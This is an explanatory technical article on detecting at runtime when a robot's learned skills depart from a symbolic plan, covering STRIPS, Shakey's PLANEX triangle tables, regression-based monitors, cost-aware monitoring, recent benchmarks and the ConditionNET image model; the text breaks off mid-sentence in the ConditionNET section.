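# Detecting at Runtime When a Learned Skill Departs from the Symbolic Plan

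## Symbolic plans, learned skills and how they come apart

Robots that carry out multi-step tasks often divide the work between a planner and a set of skills. The planner searches for a symbolic plan, which is a sequence of named actions that should lead from the present situation to the goal. Each action is listed with what must be true before it starts and what it will change. The skills carry out these actions by moving the motors. Engineers used to write skills by hand, but today a skill is often a policy, a mapping from sensor readings to movements, that a robot has learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) or by imitating demonstrations. Separating the planner from the skills lets a robot put familiar skills in a new order for a new goal without more training. But the plan depends on predictions of what each skill will do, and a learned skill may behave differently.

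An execution monitor compares what happens with what the plan predicted. Any difference between the predicted and observed states is a discrepancy. Many discrepancies are harmless. For example, a robot on its way to the sink can usually ignore a chair that somebody has moved in the next room. A discrepancy that endangers the plan or the goal is a divergence. When the monitor detects a divergence, the robot can retry the action, replan (compute a new plan from the current state), stop, or hand the decision to a person. Its engineers can also retrain the skill.

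The problem is nearly as old as robot planning. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described the program that executed plans on the robot Shakey, and warned that operations might not accomplish what they were meant to, that sensor data might be inaccurate and that mechanical tolerances might add errors. Shakey's actions were hand-written programs. Learned policies add a further difficulty because nobody has written down the situations in which they work.

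### A plan for moving a cup

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) introduced a way of describing actions that much later planning research adopted. It uses predicates, also called fluents, which are statements about the world that are true or false, such as holding(cup). An action has a name, a set of preconditions, an add list of the predicates it makes true and a delete list of those it makes false. Predicates on neither list keep their values. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) expresses this in set notation, with s as the set of predicates that are currently true. Action a can start when s contains every precondition, written Pre(a) ⊆ s, and the predicted next state is (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

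Suppose a robot has to take a cup from a table to a sink. Three actions will do it.

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick(cup) | on(cup, table), at(table), handempty | holding(cup) | on(cup, table), handempty |
| carry(cup, sink) | holding(cup), at(table) | at(sink) | at(table) |
| place(cup, sink) | holding(cup), at(sink) | in(cup, sink), handempty | holding(cup) |

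The robot starts at the table with its gripper empty, so the first state is {on(cup, table), at(table), handempty}. Applying the rule gives {at(table), holding(cup)} after the pick, {at(sink), holding(cup)} after the carry, and {at(sink), in(cup, sink), handempty} at the end, which contains the goal. The planner computes all of these states before the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes asked readers to distinguish an operator (the description in the table of operators) from the routine that moves the robot.

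### The skill behind each action

Reinforcement learning models a skill as an option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start, the policy π determines the movements, and the termination condition β gives the probability that the option ends in each state. In their example of opening a door, I contains only states with a door present, π produces the movements for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and β ends the option when the door is open.

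I and β are not equivalent to a symbolic action's preconditions and effects. Sutton and colleagues let β end an option either when it reaches its target or when an unexpected event takes the policy outside its domain. A skill that has stopped may therefore have succeeded, failed or run out of time, and, as Quartey points out, termination alone cannot establish the intended effects. The stopping rule can also be wrong when it is learned from data, as with the classifiers in *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) that learn when a skill should end.

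*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Athalye and colleagues, 2022) describes the required relation between a skill and its symbolic description as a contract. Wherever the preconditions hold, the skill should pick a concrete target state that satisfies the predicted effects, and its policy should reach that target. The skill starts only when the preconditions hold and ends when it reaches the predicted symbolic state. A plan can pass the symbolic test and still fail to run to completion. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (Andersen and Konidaris, 2017) gives the matching condition for a whole plan without mentioning predicates. A sequence of options runs to completion if and only if the starting state lies in the first option's initiation set and each option ends in a state from which the next can start.

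Silver and colleagues worked in simulated environments where the state was fully known, so they could compute which predicates were true. A robot in a kitchen needs a grounding step that works out which predicates hold from its cameras and joint sensors. A common choice for this step is now a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Some systems skip grounding after an action. The navigation executor in *EvoPlan* (2026) checks preconditions and the proposed route, sends the robot, and then writes the action's listed effects into the symbolic state without checking that they occurred. Under that scheme, the state would still contain holding(cup) with the cup on the floor, until something else went wrong. In *Recover, Discover, Plan*, the robot re-evaluates the symbolic state each time a skill ends and replans if necessary.

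### How the cup plan goes wrong

A precondition may be false at the start. For example, if the gripper still holds a sponge, handempty is false and pick(cup) should not begin. Checking is easy at this point because nothing has moved, but the check covers only the preconditions that a person or learning algorithm put in the model. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports a case where the vocabulary had no predicate for an object being clear from above, so the model could not represent a critical precondition of picking. A check based on that model would miss a saucer on top of the cup.

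A skill may end without producing an effect the plan expects. For example, the fingers may close beside the cup, so holding(cup) is false when the skill stops. A monitor that only confirms commands will miss this failure, because the command to close the gripper was sent as usual. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) defines a failure as a difference between the relations observed after the skill and the predicted ones. Exact positions need not match as long as the robot has reached the subgoal.

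The robot can also lose a condition midway, as when the cup slips out during the carry. The table doesn't represent this case well, because basic STRIPS treats an action as instantaneous and requires holding(cup) only at the start of the carry. Planning languages with durative actions handle it better. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) describes actions with separate start, overall and end conditions, and holding(cup) would be an overall condition of the carry. The type of failure also affects the repair. When a robot loses its grasp in *Symskill* (2025), the system assumes that the previous skill produced a bad grasp and needs a new target. When an effect is missing at the end, the system attributes the fault to the current skill.

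A skill can end too early or fail to end. If a stopping classifier fires when the fingers first touch the cup, pick ends too early, and an end-of-skill check will detect the missing effect. A carry that never stops, for example because the robot is rocking against a cupboard door, never reaches that check. The usual guard is a time limit. Sutton and colleagues note that a termination rule based only on the current state cannot provide one, so they also allow rules that depend on everything since the option began. They also let an agent interrupt an option before its own rule ends it. A time limit is crude, though, because it cannot distinguish a slow carry from a stuck one before it expires.

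The last case can occur without a false predicate. The cup is made of clear glass, and the policy's training data contained only opaque mugs. The scene is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the skill may work or may fail in some strange way. Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning-Based Skill Insertions for Task and Motion Planning*, bring part of this problem into the symbolic model. One of their skills uses a bar to slide an out-of-reach cup back into the workspace. They ran the finished policy from many starting states, labelled each run by whether the object ended close enough to its target, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier's output becomes a precondition, CanRetrieveFrom, so a state the policy can't handle shows up as a false predicate before the robot moves. This seems a sensible design, but the classifier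 was also trained on a limited range of objects, and there is no guarantee that its output is correct for glass if its data included none.

### Three culprits behind one alarm

Suppose the monitor reports that holding(cup) is false just after the pick. The skill may have failed because the fingers slid off the cup, in which case another attempt might work. The planner's action model may instead be wrong. For example, the cup may be too wide for this gripper, so pick(cup) can never have the effect listed for it in the table above. Or the grounding may be wrong because the cup is in the gripper but the robot's wrist hides it from the camera.

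All three cases raise the same alarm but need different responses. Retrying suits a slip. If the cup is too wide, the robot can keep retrying forever. *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005) points out this danger for Shakey's monitor when an action does not achieve the effects listed in its description. Retrying is even worse if the cup is already in the gripper, because the robot may open its fingers to try again.

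Errors in the action model are hard to rule out in advance. Fritz traces them to the qualification problem, John McCarthy's 1977 term for the impossibility of stating every condition an action needs to have its intended effects. Sometimes the evidence clearly points to an error in the model. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), an agent expects two glued blocks to rise together, but they separate. The observed positions contradict the agent's model of the glue, and the agent can then edit the simulator program it uses to make predictions. The question of misread observations hardly arose for the early systems. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) attributed mismatches to the robot's world model, its effectors (the parts that act on the world) or both, and acknowledged that their monitor treated the sensor feedback as correct.

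That simplification is no longer safe when a VLM reads the state. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) finds that reading predicates from images is substantially harder than listing the objects in them. *UniPlan* (2026), on planning for mobile robots that handle objects, reports failure in about 16% of cases. In the largest group of failures, 7.49% of all cases, the VLM found the right objects but misread their states. Those errors arose while the system was setting up the planning problem, but a monitor that relies on the same kind of reading presumably makes them too. Even if a VLM reads each predicate correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it gets a whole state of 20 predicates right only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

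A misreading can also suppress an alarm. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that must shelve a book. Because the book is near the gripper, the VLM concludes that the robot is already holding it. The resulting plan sends the robot to the shelf to place the book, which is still lying where it was.

Huang and colleagues propose a test that a robot can run by itself after a failure to help identify the cause. The robot rebuilds the earlier scene in simulation and runs the same skill there. If the simulated outcome matches the real one, the skill did what it normally does in such a scene and the prediction was wrong. If the outcomes differ, they attribute the failure to a gap between simulation and reality. The test assumes that the robot is intact and that nobody interfered. It also separates only two of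 the three possible causes of failure, because they count perception noise among the causes of the gap, so a misread scene is classed with a clumsy execution.

### Misses, false alarms and delay

A missed detection is a divergence that triggers no alarm, and the miss rate is the share of divergent runs the monitor misses. A false alarm is an alarm raised when no divergence has occurred, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a divergence that have a false alarm. Both rates depend on what counts as a divergence. A monitor that reports every discrepancy will miss very little but interrupt the robot constantly, which is why Shakey's monitor kept a table of the conditions the rest of the plan still needed.

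The miss rate and false-alarm rate aren't enough to tell how many alarms are real; that also depends on how often the skill fails. If a robot drops the cup in 50 of 1,000 carries, a monitor with a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 40 drops and raises 95 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms are real. Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. With a 2% chance of a false alarm at each check, 50 independent checks give a 64% chance of at least one. Successive camera images are far from independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but more checks would still raise it. Most monitors raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold, and moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms. Conformal prediction makes the choice of threshold less arbitrary by using held-out examples to set it so that a chosen error rate holds for new cases of the same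 kind.

Detection delay is the time from the start of the divergence to the alarm. If the cup slips two seconds into a ten-second carry, a check at the end of the skill detects the slip eight seconds late, when the robot has already reached the sink without the cup. *FRAMES* (2026) describes a monitor that runs periodically during a skill and returns one of three verdicts: in progress, success or failure. Each "in progress" after the slip adds to the delay, and if the monitor never returns "failure", the result is a miss. Delay is the hardest of the three measures to determine because someone has to decide when the divergence began; for example, the grip may have been failing for a second before the cup left the hand.

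### When two monitors disagree

Some monitors use only predicates, while others use only signals from the policy, such as its internal activations or the spread of its proposed movements. On the cup task, the two kinds will sometimes give conflicting results even when neither has malfunctioned.

Suppose the gripper has caught the cup by its rim. The predicate holding(cup) is true, just as it would be for a firm grip around the middle, so the predicate monitor raises no alarm. The training data for the place(cup, sink) policy may not have included rim grips, and a monitor on that policy may well raise an alarm. Silver and colleagues call symbolic abstractions lossy because they leave out such differences. In one of their tasks, a robot presses buttons with a stick, and where it should grip the stick depends on how far away the buttons are, yet every grip counts as Grasped(robot, stick). The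 alarm about the rim grip is false if the robot can still put the cup down, but neither monitor can establish that yet.

The reverse happens when there are two cups on the table and the robot smoothly picks up the wrong one. Every movement resembles the training data, so the policy gives no sign of trouble, but the predicates show that the intended cup is still on the table. The same pattern of alarms occurs when the robot picks up the right cup but a misread image makes the predicates wrong.

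Having the skill report its own predicates does not necessarily remove the conflict. Quartey's skills generate movements together with a forecast of the predicates those movements should bring about. Quartey evaluates whether the predicates are accurate separately from whether they agree with the consequences of the generated movements, because accuracy does not establish agreement. Quartey also states that the reports are predictions, not independent measurements of success. If the policy misclassifies an empty gripper as full, it may generate a flawless carrying motion and report holding(cup) throughout.

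## Shakey's plan monitor and the question of which discrepancies matter

Planning was slow on Shakey's computer. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) report in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* that, in a test environment of seven rooms, eight doors and a few boxes, the planner STRIPS took about two minutes to find a plan of four actions and more than twelve minutes to find one of seven. They note that many problems of execution would disappear if the system made a new plan after every action. STRIPS was too slow for that, so they wanted a program that would keep using the old plan as long as it was still useful. The program had to skip steps that events had made unnecessary. When a step failed, it had to repeat part of the plan or, if that could not help, call STRIPS again.

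Shakey's plan monitor was a program called PLANEX. At each step, it had to determine whether the part of the plan executed so far had produced the expected results, which part had to run next for the task to succeed, and whether that part could run in the current state. A list of actions alone doesn't contain enough information for this. If a predicted effect is missing, for instance, the list doesn't show whether any later action depends on it.

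### Building a triangle table

Fikes and colleagues keep the missing information in a triangle table. For a plan of n actions, the table has n + 1 rows and columns numbered 0 to n. Each column from 1 onwards belongs to one action. Its top cell holds the predicates that the action adds, and the cells below hold whichever of them later actions have not yet deleted. Column 0 holds the predicates from the initial state that the plan relies on. Row i therefore shows the predicates available to the plan just before action i, and the last row shows those available at the end.

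The marked entries in row i are the predicates STRIPS used during planning to prove that action i's preconditions would hold. In the last row, they are the predicates that prove the goal. An unmarked entry is a side effect that the action or goal on its row does not need.

In their worked example, a robot is in room R1 and a box, BOX1, is in room R2. Door D1 joins R1 and R2, and door D2 joins R2 and a third room, R3. The goal is to have some box in R1. STRIPS finds a plan of two actions: the robot goes through D1 into R2, written GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), and then pushes the box back through D1 into R1, written PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1).

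| | Column 0: initial state | Column 1: added by GOTHRU | Column 2: added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (before GOTHRU) | INROOM(ROBOT, R1), CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) | | |
| Row 2 (before PUSHTHRU) | INROOM(BOX1, R2), CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) | INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | |
| Row 3 (goal) | BOX(BOX1) | | INROOM(BOX1, R1), INROOM(ROBOT, R1) (unmarked) |

Every entry is marked except the last one, because the goal concerns only the box. Column 1 is empty in row 3 because the push takes the robot out of R2 again. This table leaves out one general rule, that doors work in both directions.

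Kernel i of the table is the rectangle that covers row i and every row below it, from column 0 to column i − 1. Kernel 2, for example, covers rows 2 and 3 of columns 0 and 1. Its marked entries are the conditions that the plan needs from action 2 onwards but that those actions do not supply themselves. If all of them are true, the robot can start at action 2 and should reach the goal.

| Kernel | Marked entries | What PLANEX does if this is the highest true kernel |
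|---|---|---|
| 3 | BOX(BOX1), INROOM(BOX1, R1) | Stops, because the goal holds |
| 2 | BOX(BOX1), INROOM(BOX1, R2), CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2), INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | Pushes the box through D1 |
| 1 | BOX(BOX1), INROOM(BOX1, R2), CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2), INROOM(ROBOT, R1) | Goes through D1 |

After each action, PLANEX tests the kernels from the highest number down and acts on the first true one. If none is true, STRIPS replans. When everything goes well, this procedure runs the actions in order.

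### When the robot or the box is in the wrong room

Suppose the robot goes through D1 but slips back into R1. Kernel 3 is false because the box is still in R2. Kernel 2 is false because the robot is not in R2. Kernel 1 is true, so PLANEX sends the robot through the door again. The procedure doesn't count attempts, so it can retry endlessly, as Fritz warned.

Now suppose somebody carries the box into R1 while the robot is on its way. Kernel 3 is then true, so PLANEX stops at once. The robot may be in R2, whereas the finished plan would have left it in R1, but PLANEX ignores the difference because INROOM(ROBOT, R1) is not marked.

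The case of the third room depends on PLANEX running a generalised version of the plan, in which STRIPS has replaced names with parameters wherever the preconditions allow it. The goal then fixes some of these parameters again. For this task it fixes BOX1 and R1, and leaves open the doors, the robot's starting room and the room where it finds the box. So kernel 1 requires only that the box is in a room next to the robot's and that some door joins the box's room to R1.

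Suppose the robot has reached R2 and the box has gone to R3. Kernels 3 and 2 are false because the robot and the box are in different rooms. Kernel 1 is also false because, although the robot can get from R2 to R3 through D2, no door joins R3 to R1. STRIPS therefore has to replan, but the new part can be short. The robot goes through D2 and pushes the box back into R2, which makes kernel 2 true, and the last action of the old plan then completes the task. Fikes and colleagues say that a short sequence to get back onto the old plan is typically enough. If a door joined R3 to R1, kernel 1 would be true and PLANEX would fetch the box by the new route without replanning.

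Neighbouring kernels share most of their cells, so PLANEX does not test each kernel from scratch. It works through the table roughly from left to right and from the bottom up, and never checks cells to the right of one it has found false. In the slipping-robot example, it checks each cell once. The bottom-left cell belongs to every kernel, so if it is false, a single test is enough to show that a new plan is needed.

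By this test, a discrepancy matters if it falsifies a marked entry in the kernel that PLANEX would otherwise have used, or if it makes a later kernel true and so allows a shortcut. The robot can ignore any other discrepancy, such as a second box that turns up in R2.

The answer is only as good as the action descriptions, though. In this example, GOTHRU does not require the door to be open, so if D1 is shut, kernel 1 stays true and PLANEX keeps trying to send the robot through it. The descriptions Fikes and colleagues used in their experiments do require an open door. PLANEX can also continue after the goal has been met. The goal asks for any box in R1, but the last row names BOX1 because that was the box in the proof. If somebody puts a different box in R1, the task is done, yet kernel 3 is false and the robot goes on to fetch BOX1. A footnote in the paper describes a more general table that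 could reduce this problem, but Fikes and colleagues decided against it as too complicated.

### Regression and the annotated plan

Several later planning systems attached similar conditions to their plans, each computing them as part of its own planning method. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, showed that all these conditions are instances of regression, which makes the technique available to any planner.

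To regress a condition through an action is to work out what must be true before the action so that the condition is true after it. For STRIPS actions this is simple. If the action adds the predicate, nothing is needed beforehand. If the action deletes it, no earlier state will do. Otherwise the predicate must already be true. Fritz and McIlraith regress the goal and all remaining preconditions back to each step of the plan. In the set notation used for the cup plan, with the goal as the last condition Gₘ₊₁, the condition for step i is

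Gᵢ = Pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Gᵢ₊₁ − Add(aᵢ)),

provided that aᵢ deletes nothing in Gᵢ₊₁. An annotated plan is the list of actions with their conditions: (G₁, a₁), (G₂, a₂) and so on.

For the cup, the goal is in(cup, sink). Placing adds it, so the condition for place is just place's own preconditions, holding(cup) and at(sink). The step before, carry, adds at(sink), so the condition for carry leaves that out. It keeps holding(cup), which carry does not add, and includes at(table) from carry's own preconditions.

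| Action | Condition for running the plan from here |
|---|---|
| pick(cup) | on(cup, table), at(table), handempty |
| carry(cup, sink) | holding(cup), at(table) |
| place(cup, sink) | holding(cup), at(sink) |

The monitor first tests whether the goal is true in the actual state. If it is not, the monitor tests the condition of the last action, then the one before it, and so on until one holds. It executes the corresponding action, observes the new state and starts again from the goal. If no condition holds, the robot replans. If a cup falls back onto the table just after the pick, only the first condition is true, so the robot picks it up again. If the cup falls on the floor halfway to the sink, none of the conditions is true, so the robot replans.

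Fritz and McIlraith call a plan valid in a state if every remaining action will be possible when its turn comes and the goal will hold at the end. They prove that the algorithm executes action i exactly when the plan from i onwards is valid in the actual state and no later starting point is. So it never continues an invalid plan or abandons one that would still work. This result is stronger than the kernels' guarantee, because a true kernel is sufficient for the rest of the plan to work but not necessary. It contains the predicates of one particular proof, and another proof may exist. For the second box, regression uses the goal as stated, so the monitor would stop.

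### A valid plan that is no longer the best

A plan can remain valid after a cheaper one becomes available. In one of Fritz and McIlraith's examples, an agent buys goods at one of two markets and brings them to a depot. Suppose the trip to the first market costs 10 and each item there costs 3, while the trip to the second costs 16 and each item costs 2. For four items, the first market is cheaper, at 22 compared with 24. If the order rises to eight items before the agent leaves, the second market is cheaper, at 32 compared with 34. Every precondition of the old plan still holds, so a monitor that checks only validity would not flag it.

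To detect such cases, the monitor must track alternative plans. Fritz and McIlraith use a planner based on A* search, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost. The search leaves a list of partial plans that looked worse or were impossible. They annotate each step of the chosen plan with formulas for the estimated cost of these alternatives and of the plan itself, all regressed to the current state. When a discrepancy occurs, the monitor identifies which predicates or quantities differ from the prediction and re-evaluates only the formulas that mention them. A price change at a market that appears in none of the formulas requires no re-evaluation. If a possible alternative now has a lower estimated cost than the plan, the robot replans.

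Fritz and McIlraith tested their monitor on 2,574 cases from a purchasing domain. In each case, they changed one fact or quantity and ran both the monitor and a complete replanning. The monitor was 209 times faster on average and slower in only 8 cases. In a second domain, it was 140 times faster on average.

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the robot must still compute a new plan whenever the monitor triggers replanning. In the purchasing domain, the monitor confirmed the old plan in 1,785 cases, found it invalid in 105 and suspected a better plan in the other 684. If replanning took equally long in every case, having to replan in 789 of 2,574 would limit the overall gain to about a factor of three. The actual gain depends on how often real discrepancies matter, which a test with systematic changes cannot measure. Of the 684 suspicions, 340 were false alarms,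 where replanning found that the old plan was still optimal. False alarms occur because the monitor's test guarantees that a plan is optimal if it passes, but a plan that fails may also be optimal, since a promising partial plan can turn out to be worse than the old plan or impossible to complete.

### When looking costs something

A robot can also use an annotated plan to tell which predicates to observe and which to ignore. But the validity algorithm doesn't account for the time and effort of each observation, and a robot may have to turn its camera, move closer or wait for an answer. Boutilier (2000), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, treats monitoring as a decision problem that takes the time and effort of every check into account.

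The example is a drive from A through B to C, where the road from B to C may become impassable. The driver can pay for a report on that road before leaving A, before leaving B, or not at all. For a check at B, the expected value of the information is

EVOI(B) = Pr(B) · (v(π_B) − v(π_fail)),

where Pr(B) is the probability that the road has failed by then, v(π_B) is the value of the best alternative from B, and v(π_fail) is the value of discovering the problem by driving into it. In the simplest case, where reports are always right, the check is worth making if this value exceeds its cost.

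One of Boutilier's test problems shows how much timing matters. A three-step plan is worth 20 if it succeeds. If the agent knows at the start that the third action cannot work, its best alternative is worth 12. Just before the third action, the best alternative is worth only 4, and an agent that finds out by trying the action ends up with 2. Checking the third precondition reduces the agent's total by 0.7. Knowing about a failure just before the third action gains the agent 2, so by the formula, a check is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 35%. At the start, the same knowledge gains 10, and the threshold is 7%. Preconditions have a 1% chance of failing at each step, so one that held at the start has only about a 2% chance of having failed by the third action, which is too low to justify the late check. Finding a failure earlier would gain the agent more, but an early check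 cannot detect a failure that has not happened yet.

The full model also allows for mistaken reports, so the agent can't be certain which preconditions hold and has to keep a probability for each. Before every action it decides what to check, then whether to continue or abandon the plan. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for a sequence of decisions under uncertain information. With n preconditions there are 2ⁿ possible states and up to 2ⁿ combinations of checks, so finding an exact solution quickly becomes impractical. Solving the three-step problem exactly took 2.7 hours.

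Boutilier's approximation solves a small problem for each precondition separately and abandons the plan if any of the solutions calls for it. This took about six seconds, and the decisions were within 5% of the optimal value on average, with a worst case of about 17%. When each precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, as is presumably usual at the start of a plan, all the tested decisions were optimal. The comparison with optimal decisions covers only one problem, because the others were too hard to solve exactly. The method also needs failure probabilities and the values of alternative plans in advance, and it assumes that preconditions fail independently, which would be false if, for example, a power cut disabled three appliances at once.

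### Plans that run without a check

Monitors of this kind are decades old, but many systems go without them. Niemueller, Hofmann and Lakemeyer, in *CLIPS-based Execution for PDDL Planners*, describe the dispatcher of ROSPlan, a software framework for robot task planning. It publishes the actions of a plan one at a time, and external programs carry them out. The dispatcher does not evaluate preconditions during execution, so it may start an action that cannot succeed. It does not update the predicates afterwards either, and leaves this to whoever writes the program for each action. (Niemueller and colleagues describe the version released at the time, and mention unreleased code that they could not verify.)

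Their own executive takes its preconditions and effects from the same domain file as the planner. It also lets an engineer declare a predicate as "sensed". When an action should change a sensed predicate, the executive waits for an observation to report the change before updating its state, and treats a deviation as input for monitoring. If holding(cup) were declared as sensed and the robot's fingers closed on air, the executive would keep waiting for that observation, and a time limit would have to catch the failure.

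*EvoPlan* tests preconditions before each action and monitors speed and clearance while the robot drives, but it assumes that actions have the effects listed in the domain file. This also weakens the precondition test. To the extent that the symbolic state consists of assumed effects, the test compares the plan with its own predictions, and these will agree whatever has happened in the room. This may be tolerable for a robot that only drives, since the navigation software reports many failures itself. In simulated missions to find and inspect objects, every plan was valid, and trials failed because the robot gave up on navigation goals. A robot with a gripper would have more ways to fail without the failure being reported.

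### Alarms in the kitchen

Two symbolic monitors did badly on a recent benchmark, *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 20,000 generated episodes of household tasks such as making coffee or folding clothes. In 12,000 of them, the simulated person makes a mistake of a kind known from studies of cognitive impairment, such as leaving out a step or stirring with a fork. A monitor sees the actions one by one and has to raise an alarm when something goes wrong. The first monitor, which checks whether each action's preconditions hold, raised an alarm on fewer than 5% of the faulty test episodes and on none of the correct ones. The second, which tracks a plan and recomputes it whenever the person departs from it, raised an alarm on 62% of the correct episodes.

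The figure is low largely because of how Wang and colleagues built the faulty episodes. They wanted every mistake to be physically possible, so for seven of the nine kinds of mistake they kept only episodes in which every precondition holds. For the other two, using the wrong object or the wrong tool, they relaxed one condition, such as the requirement that stirring needs a spoon. A precondition checker can therefore react only to these substitutions, which are the main mistake in about an eighth of the faulty test episodes. The benchmark leaves out the cases a precondition checker is meant to catch, where one mistake blocks a step further on. For example, somebody who forgets to fill the kettle has no water to pour afterwards. A robot whose skills fail would presumably produce many more of these cases, so the 5% is weak evidence of how a checker would perform on a robot.

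The high figure is related to plan length. After an unexpected action, the plan-tracking monitor compares the length of the new plan with what should have remained of the old one, and at the threshold used in the test, a single wasted step triggers an alarm. But the correct episodes are not shortest plans, because the generator shuffles the order of subgoals and plans each one separately. The monitor is also given the goal only in general terms, such as some bread on some plate, and must infer which objects the person will use. When Wang and colleagues gave it the exact goal of each episode, false alarms fell from 62% to 33%. (Both figures leave out a few episodes that the monitor did not finish in time.) Real people would probably trigger even more false alarms, because everyday activity includes harmless redundancy that the generated episodes lack.

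In Fritz and McIlraith's terms, the plan-tracking monitor mostly reacts to a loss of optimality, while the task is to detect errors. A person who walks back for the sugar follows a longer plan than necessary but has made no mistake. The monitor did much better with a simple test of the goal at the end. If the person declared the task finished and the goal was not met, the test confirmed an omission, and it produced no false alarms. Used alone, the test would rank a random faulty episode above a random correct one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitor without the test scored 67%. The drawback of the test is that the alarm comes only after the person has finished.

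### Where the predicates come from

The monitors in HelpMeOut receive actions as already recognised symbols, so Wang and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a monitor could achieve with real video. Fritz and McIlraith likewise assume that the actual state is provided, perhaps by some method of state estimation, though they allow it to be incomplete. Their theorem concerns validity in that state, so if the state is wrong, the monitor may continue an invalid plan without detecting the problem.

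PLANEX tests its kernels against a stored model of the world, starting from the goal, which makes some errors in that model especially serious. If the model wrongly places BOX1 in R1, kernel 3 tests as true and PLANEX stops, with the box still in R2 and no further action that might reveal the mistake. Fikes and colleagues describe the strategy as rather optimistic, and it also assumes that the robot perceives the world accurately.

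Boutilier's model is the partial exception because it allows a check to return the wrong answer. It still requires separate error rates for preconditions that hold and preconditions that have failed. An engineer can measure these rates for a touch sensor, but nobody is likely to have them beforehand for a VLM that must judge holding(cup) in a kitchen it has never seen. Two of the newer systems start from this difficulty. ConditionNET learns to judge preconditions and effects from images, and RoVLaP replans when the perceived state of the world is uncertain.

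## ConditionNET: learning preconditions and effects from images

The monitors described so far depend on a person to write down each action's preconditions and effects, and on some other process to work out which predicates are true. *ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) replaces both with one neural network. The network takes a camera frame and an action described in words, such as "pick up the bottle", and classifies the frame as showing the action's precondition, its effect, or neither. Sliwowski and Lee use a camera because gripper and force sensors can't detect that a robot has picked up the orange juice instead of the apple juice.

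ConditionNET doesn't use predicates, so it has no add and delete lists from which a planner could compute the next state. A planner therefore can't search with it, and the robot in the experiments follows a task plan prepared in advance. Without predicates, the network also doesn't identify which condition is missing when it outputs "neither". Sliwowski and Lee leave explaining failures to future work.

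### Learned predicates for a tower of blocks

An earlier system kept the symbolic descriptions and learned only to determine whether each predicate was true. In *Reactive Long Horizon Task Execution via Visual Skill and Precondition Models*, Mukherjee, Paxton and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm build towers from four coloured blocks. Separate classifiers used a depth camera and the arm's joint angles to detect whether one block was on another, whether a block was in the gripper and whether a block had nothing on top. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the classifiers in simulation, where the software has the position of every block and can label the examples automatically.

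Before each skill, the robot tests that skill's preconditions. If any is false, it goes back to the latest earlier skill in the plan whose preconditions all hold, and resumes there. For example, if the robot is meant to grasp a blue block and stack it on a red one but misses the grasp, it can't stack because its gripper is empty. It goes back to the grasp, which is still possible, and repeats it. If no earlier skill is possible, or the robot has already retried a skill five times, it makes a new plan, up to a limit of five plans.

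The robot never tests a skill's effects. If the blue block slides off the red one after the release, nothing prevents the robot from moving on to the next skill, grasping the green block. It would then put the green block on the blue one, which is now on the table, and would discover the problem only when the plan ended with the goal still false. PLANEX, which searches backwards from the goal, would detect the slip immediately because its kernel would include the condition that blue is on red.

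| | Stacking, simulation | Reordering a tower, simulation | Stacking, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries or replanning | 229 of 250 | 210 of 250 | 1 of 10 |
| Retries only | 239 of 250 | 223 of 250 | 6 of 10 |
| Retries and replanning | 245 of 250 | 240 of 250 | 8 of 10 |

The largest gain was on the real robot, where the skills were least precise. Mukherjee and colleagues had expected the classifiers to transfer from simulation better than the movement policies, and the result is consistent with that, although there were only ten trials. Replanning helped when a tower toppled and a block rolled out of reach, because the old plan had no step for pulling the block back.

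### Two transformers and two losses

ConditionNET learns from recordings of a robot carrying out actions. Each recording comes with a description of the action, a label for success or failure, and marks that divide it into a preparation phase, a core phase and a phase afterwards. People still have to supply this information, but marking times in a video takes less expertise than writing planning operators.

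The network starts with DINOv2, an existing image model that Sliwowski and Lee leave unchanged. DINOv2 divides the frame into 16 × 16 patches and produces a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each. A first transformer, the State Transformer, adds a summary vector and combines information across all the vectors. The summary should encode the general state of the scene, such as where the gripper is and whether it is open.

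Much of this is irrelevant to any one action. If the robot is putting a spatula on a cutting board, the broccoli on the table doesn't matter. The second stage, the Condition Transformer, therefore replaces the summary vector with a vector for the action's description, computed by the text encoder of an existing model, CLIP. A small classifier turns this stage's output into probabilities for the three answers.

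The description is essential because the same frame can have different meanings. A bottle standing on the table is the precondition for picking it up and the effect of putting it down. Sliwowski and Lee also use this overlap to create more training examples. Without the second stage, anomaly detection accuracy on their combined data fell from 96% to 62%.

The main training objective is cross-entropy. For each frame, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

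The consistency loss uses a pair of frames from the same recording, one from before the action and one from after it. Subtracting the first frame's summary vector from the second's gives a vector for the change. The idea is that this change should be enough to identify the action. For recording i in a training batch, the loss is

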